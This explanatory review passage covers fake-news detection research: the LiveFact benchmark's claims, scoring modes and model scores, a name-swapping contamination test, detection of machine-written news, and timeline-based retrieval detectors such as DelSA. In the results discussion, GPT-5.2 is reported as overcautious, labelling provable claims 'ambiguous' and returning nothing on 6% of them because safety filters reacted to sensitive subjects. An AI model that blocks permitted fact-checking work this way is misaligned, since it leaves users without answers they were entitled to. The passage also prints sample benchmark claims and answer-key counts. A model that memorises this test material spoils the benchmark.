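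A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then wrote a short background note on the people and places involved and a set of claims about each event. The researchers reviewed every claim at least three times and replaced those they couldn't agree on. More than 90% passed. The result was 4,392 claims: 1,468 real, 1,451 fake and 1,473 ambiguous.

The January 2026 round, published as *livefact 2026 01*, has typical examples of real, fake and ambiguous claims. A real one is that Bulgaria has become the 21st country to adopt the euro. A fake one is that the prime minister has announced a delay until 2028. An ambiguous one is that the government's main reason was to speed up foreign investment, which the reports neither confirm nor rule out.

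LiveFact has two scoring modes. In classification mode, the correct answer is the final verdict, regardless of how much evidence the model has. In inference mode, the correct answer is "ambiguous" whenever the evidence so far is too thin for a human expert to decide, so the answer key changes with the date:

| Evidence up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
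| Headline date | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

Xu and colleagues tested 22 models, 18 of them in the main comparison. They calculated accuracy and macro-F1 for both modes at all three dates, and averaged the 12 results into an overall score. The table shows a selection of the results, in percent. The last row is calculated from the answer keys.

| Model | Final truth, 3 days after (accuracy) | Final truth, 3 days before (accuracy) | Inference mode, 3 days before (accuracy) | Inference mode, 3 days before (macro-F1) | Average of all 12 |
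|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 82.1 | 52.3 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.8 | 55.8 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.0 | 51.9 | 68.4 | 53.7 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3 | 47.6 | 80.7 | 64.2 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.8 | 44.9 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 40.7 | 78.7 | 60.3 | 50.0 |
| Always "ambiguous" | 33.5 | 33.5 | 84.2 | 30.5 | 30.9 |

Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download, has the best overall score, 72.4%. However, that average includes two classification scores from three days before the event, when a model mostly has to guess, and Xu and colleagues warn against reading these as fact-checking ability. Without those two scores, Qwen3-235B ties with GPT-5.2 at 76.8%.

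The models differ more in how they handle missing evidence. Three days before the event, Llama-3.3-70B usually answers "real" or "fake", while GPT-5.2 usually answers "ambiguous" and has the highest macro-F1 of the 18 models. Xu and colleagues measure this caution as the gap between a model's inference accuracy and its classification accuracy at that date (inference minus classification). The gap is easy to inflate, since a program that always answers "ambiguous" would have a gap of 51 points, larger than any real model's. Llama-3.1-8B has a gap of 38 points but is right only half the time once the evidence is available.

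Most of GPT-5.2's errors are overcautious. Of the 1,390 claims that the headline-date evidence proves fake, it labelled 83% fake, 11% ambiguous and only three claims real. It returned nothing for another 6%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to safety filters reacting to sensitive subjects. A fact-checker could tolerate these errors more easily than false claims labelled real.

Test settings can also make a model look far worse than it is. Kimi-K2-Thinking writes out its reasoning before answering. It averaged 1.8% when Xu and colleagues limited its output to 128 tokens (short pieces of text), and 54.6% when they raised the limit to 1,024.

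### Swapping the names

To find out whether a model is recalling an event instead of reading the evidence, Xu and colleagues replace the names in the claim, background note and headlines with invented ones, so that "Trump" might become "Wannetta". They took the test from Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, which deals with models that have read about the same events in other words. The contamination score is

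SSA factor = Δ × OTR × 100,

where Δ is the drop in performance after the swap and OTR, the overturn rate, is the share of verdicts that change.

They tested this by deliberately training three models on the benchmark's answers. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with evidence from three days after the event rose from 77.0% to 99.9%. The contaminated copy's accuracy fell to 84.8% with invented names. Averaged over all the tests, its Δ was 15.2% and its OTR was 34.0%, which gives a factor of 0.152 × 0.340 × 100 = 5.2, compared with 0.08 for the original model.

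The figure of 0.08 can't be right, because it relies on an overturn rate of 1.5%. If only 1.5% of verdicts change, accuracy can't change by more than 1.5 points, but the original model's accuracy changed by an average of 7.9 points across the two modes and three dates. So the overturn rate must be at least 7.9%, and the factor at least 0.4. That is still far below 5.2, so the test does detect heavy contamination. It is less clear whether the test would detect a model that has read only a few articles about the events. Accuracy can also drop without contamination, because invented names stop a model from using legitimate background knowledge.

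### What the LiveFact claims leave out

The contaminated Qwen3-30B scored 84.8% on the swapped claims and the original model scored 71.4%, so much of the gain from training on the answers remained after the names were changed. The contaminated model may have memorised the rest of the wording or learned how o4-mini tends to phrase real, fake and ambiguous claims.

The published examples suggest that the claims follow patterns. All ten ambiguous claims for the first five events in the January round attribute a motive or intention to somebody. Some fake claims contain mistakes unrelated to the event. One, written for a story from January 2026, describes a secret plan to rejoin the EU single market "by 2025". Another, in the February round (*livefact 2026 02*), quotes Olaf Scholz as German chancellor, though he had left office in May 2025. Training a word-count classifier on one month's claims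 and testing it on the next month's, without giving it any evidence, would show how well the wording alone predicts the labels.

The evidence in LiveFact is also easier to use than what a fact-checker would find. Every event comes from Google News, so there are always reports about it, and the model doesn't have to search for them. LiveFact measures how well a model compares a claim with headlines, which is only one part of checking the news.

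The November 2025 claims were new to GPT-5.2, whose training data end in August 2025, but later models may have been trained on text about the same events. Xu and colleagues repeated the test on 4,222 claims from December 2025 with eight models, and Qwen3-235B again came first, with 71.0%. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in the published results, and newer ones may well score higher.

### News written by machines

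Language models also write news, both true and false. Schuster and colleagues had shown with Grover that recognising a machine's style doesn't reveal whether a text is misleading. In 2023, Su and colleagues found that fake news detectors were biased against machine-written text. According to the summary in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), the detectors caught machine-written fake news more readily than human-written fake news, but also flagged true articles that a language model had paraphrased.

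Later results, however, suggest that fake news is harder to detect when a language model has written or paraphrased it. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) reports that methods designed for human-written fake news do significantly worse on machine-written fakes. *The Role of Sentiment Shift* found in experiments that detectors had more trouble with fake news paraphrased by a language model than with the human-written versions.

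The studies used different detectors and different ways of producing the text, so both findings may be correct. A detector that relies on style will classify machine-written text by whether it resembles the fake or the real articles in its training data. Rewriting an article in another style can change a detector's verdict even when the facts stay the same.

Flagging true articles as fake could become the more serious error as newsrooms use language models for routine editing. Suppose the detector in the earlier example still catches 95% of fakes and flags 5% of human-written true articles, but flags 40% of machine-edited true ones. If 30% of true articles are machine-edited, it flags 15.5% of all true articles. In a feed where 10% of articles are fake, its precision falls from 68% to 41%. A fair test therefore needs true and false articles from both human and machine writers, with separate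 error rates for each group.

Readers are unlikely to catch what automated detectors miss. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) analyses 2,318 judgements of text from six families of language models and finds that people could not distinguish machine-written from human-written news.

### Looking things up

A detector with access to outside information can, in principle, tell whether the ministry closed 14 clinics or 40. Most such systems list the claims in an article, search for evidence on each one, and base their verdict on what they find. The systems of He and colleagues repeat this in a loop, with each search depending on earlier results. Gemini 3.0 Pro turned to a new aspect of the topic 1.2 times per claim on the flagged claims and 1.5 times on the others. Prior knowledge apparently helps a model search as well as answer.

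Checking claims one at a time can miss a false story made of true parts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a story that the congressman Adam Schiff described Donald Trump's call with the Ukrainian president before the White House released its memorandum of the call. Both events happened, but the memorandum came out a day before Schiff's description. A system that checks each event separately will find support for both and may accept the whole story as true. Wang and colleagues call this the "evidence coherence trap".

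The DelSA detector compares two timelines. A language model uses dates and phrases such as "earlier" to work out the order of events that the article implies, so a legitimate flashback doesn't count as an error. DelSA then finds a Wikipedia sentence for each event and sorts the events by the dates in those sentences. The classifier receives the difference between each event's positions in the two timelines.

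One of their test articles concerns the post office in Ebor, which opened in 1868, closed in 1869 and reopened in 1910. The article placed the opening last:

| Event | Position in the article's timeline | Position by evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Reopening | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Opening | 3 | 1 | −2 |

In an accurate article, every difference would be zero. The method depends on finding the right sentence for each event. DelSA's first search for this article returned passages about regional closures and another rural post office, which were on the right subject but did not help date the events, and it classified the article as real. It corrected the verdict only after several rounds of choosing new evidence, guided by feedback from the correct label. This feedback is available only in training, and DelSA selects its evidence just once when in use.

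The table gives accuracies on ChronoFake, the researchers' collection of correctly and wrongly ordered stories. The last column gives results for models trained only on PolitiFact and GossipCop stories.

| Detector | Evidence | Trained on ChronoFake | Not trained on ChronoFake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "true" | none | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| BERT | text | 0.797 | not tested |
| DRES | text | 0.819 | 0.664 |
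| LIFE | text | 0.663 | not tested |
| IMRRF | text and retrieval | 0.746 | not tested |
| MUSER | text and retrieval | 0.765 | 0.554 |
| DelSA | text, retrieval and timelines | 0.892 | 0.697 |

DelSA clearly scores best when it has trained on this kind of article. Without that training, it is only two points better than labelling every article true, so it has not learned a general way to check chronology. The text-only scores are surprisingly high, given that every event in the fake articles is real. BERT must be using something in the text, perhaps contradictory dates or awkward transitions where the order was changed. LIFE was designed to recognise machine-written fake news, but the true articles in this collection are also machine-written, and it does worse than labelling every article true.

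Retrieval doesn't always improve detection of ordinary fake news either. MUSER and IMRRF reached 0.746 and 0.724 on PolitiFact stories, well below BERT's 0.850. A classifier can do well on these old collections from the wording alone, and irrelevant search results can make classification harder. DelSA beat BERT on PolitiFact, but its language model, gpt-5.4-mini, is much newer than the stories, and its training data may include information about them.

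Retrieval tests also need a cut-off date for the search. A system that checks a 2025 claim in 2026 may find a published fact-check that wasn't available when the claim began to spread. LiveFact's dated evidence prevents this, but the system is given the headlines and doesn't have to search for them. A combined test would let the system do its own search, limited to pages published by a given date.

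The hardest case for retrieval is an invented story that no reliable outlet has covered. A search may find nothing, but that doesn't prove the story false, since a search for a true report of a small local event may also find nothing. Wikipedia, DelSA's only source, will often have nothing on a story that is a few hours old. The right answer is then "insufficient evidence", as it was for 30 of He and colleagues' 154 clean claims, but DelSA can only answer "real" or "fake".
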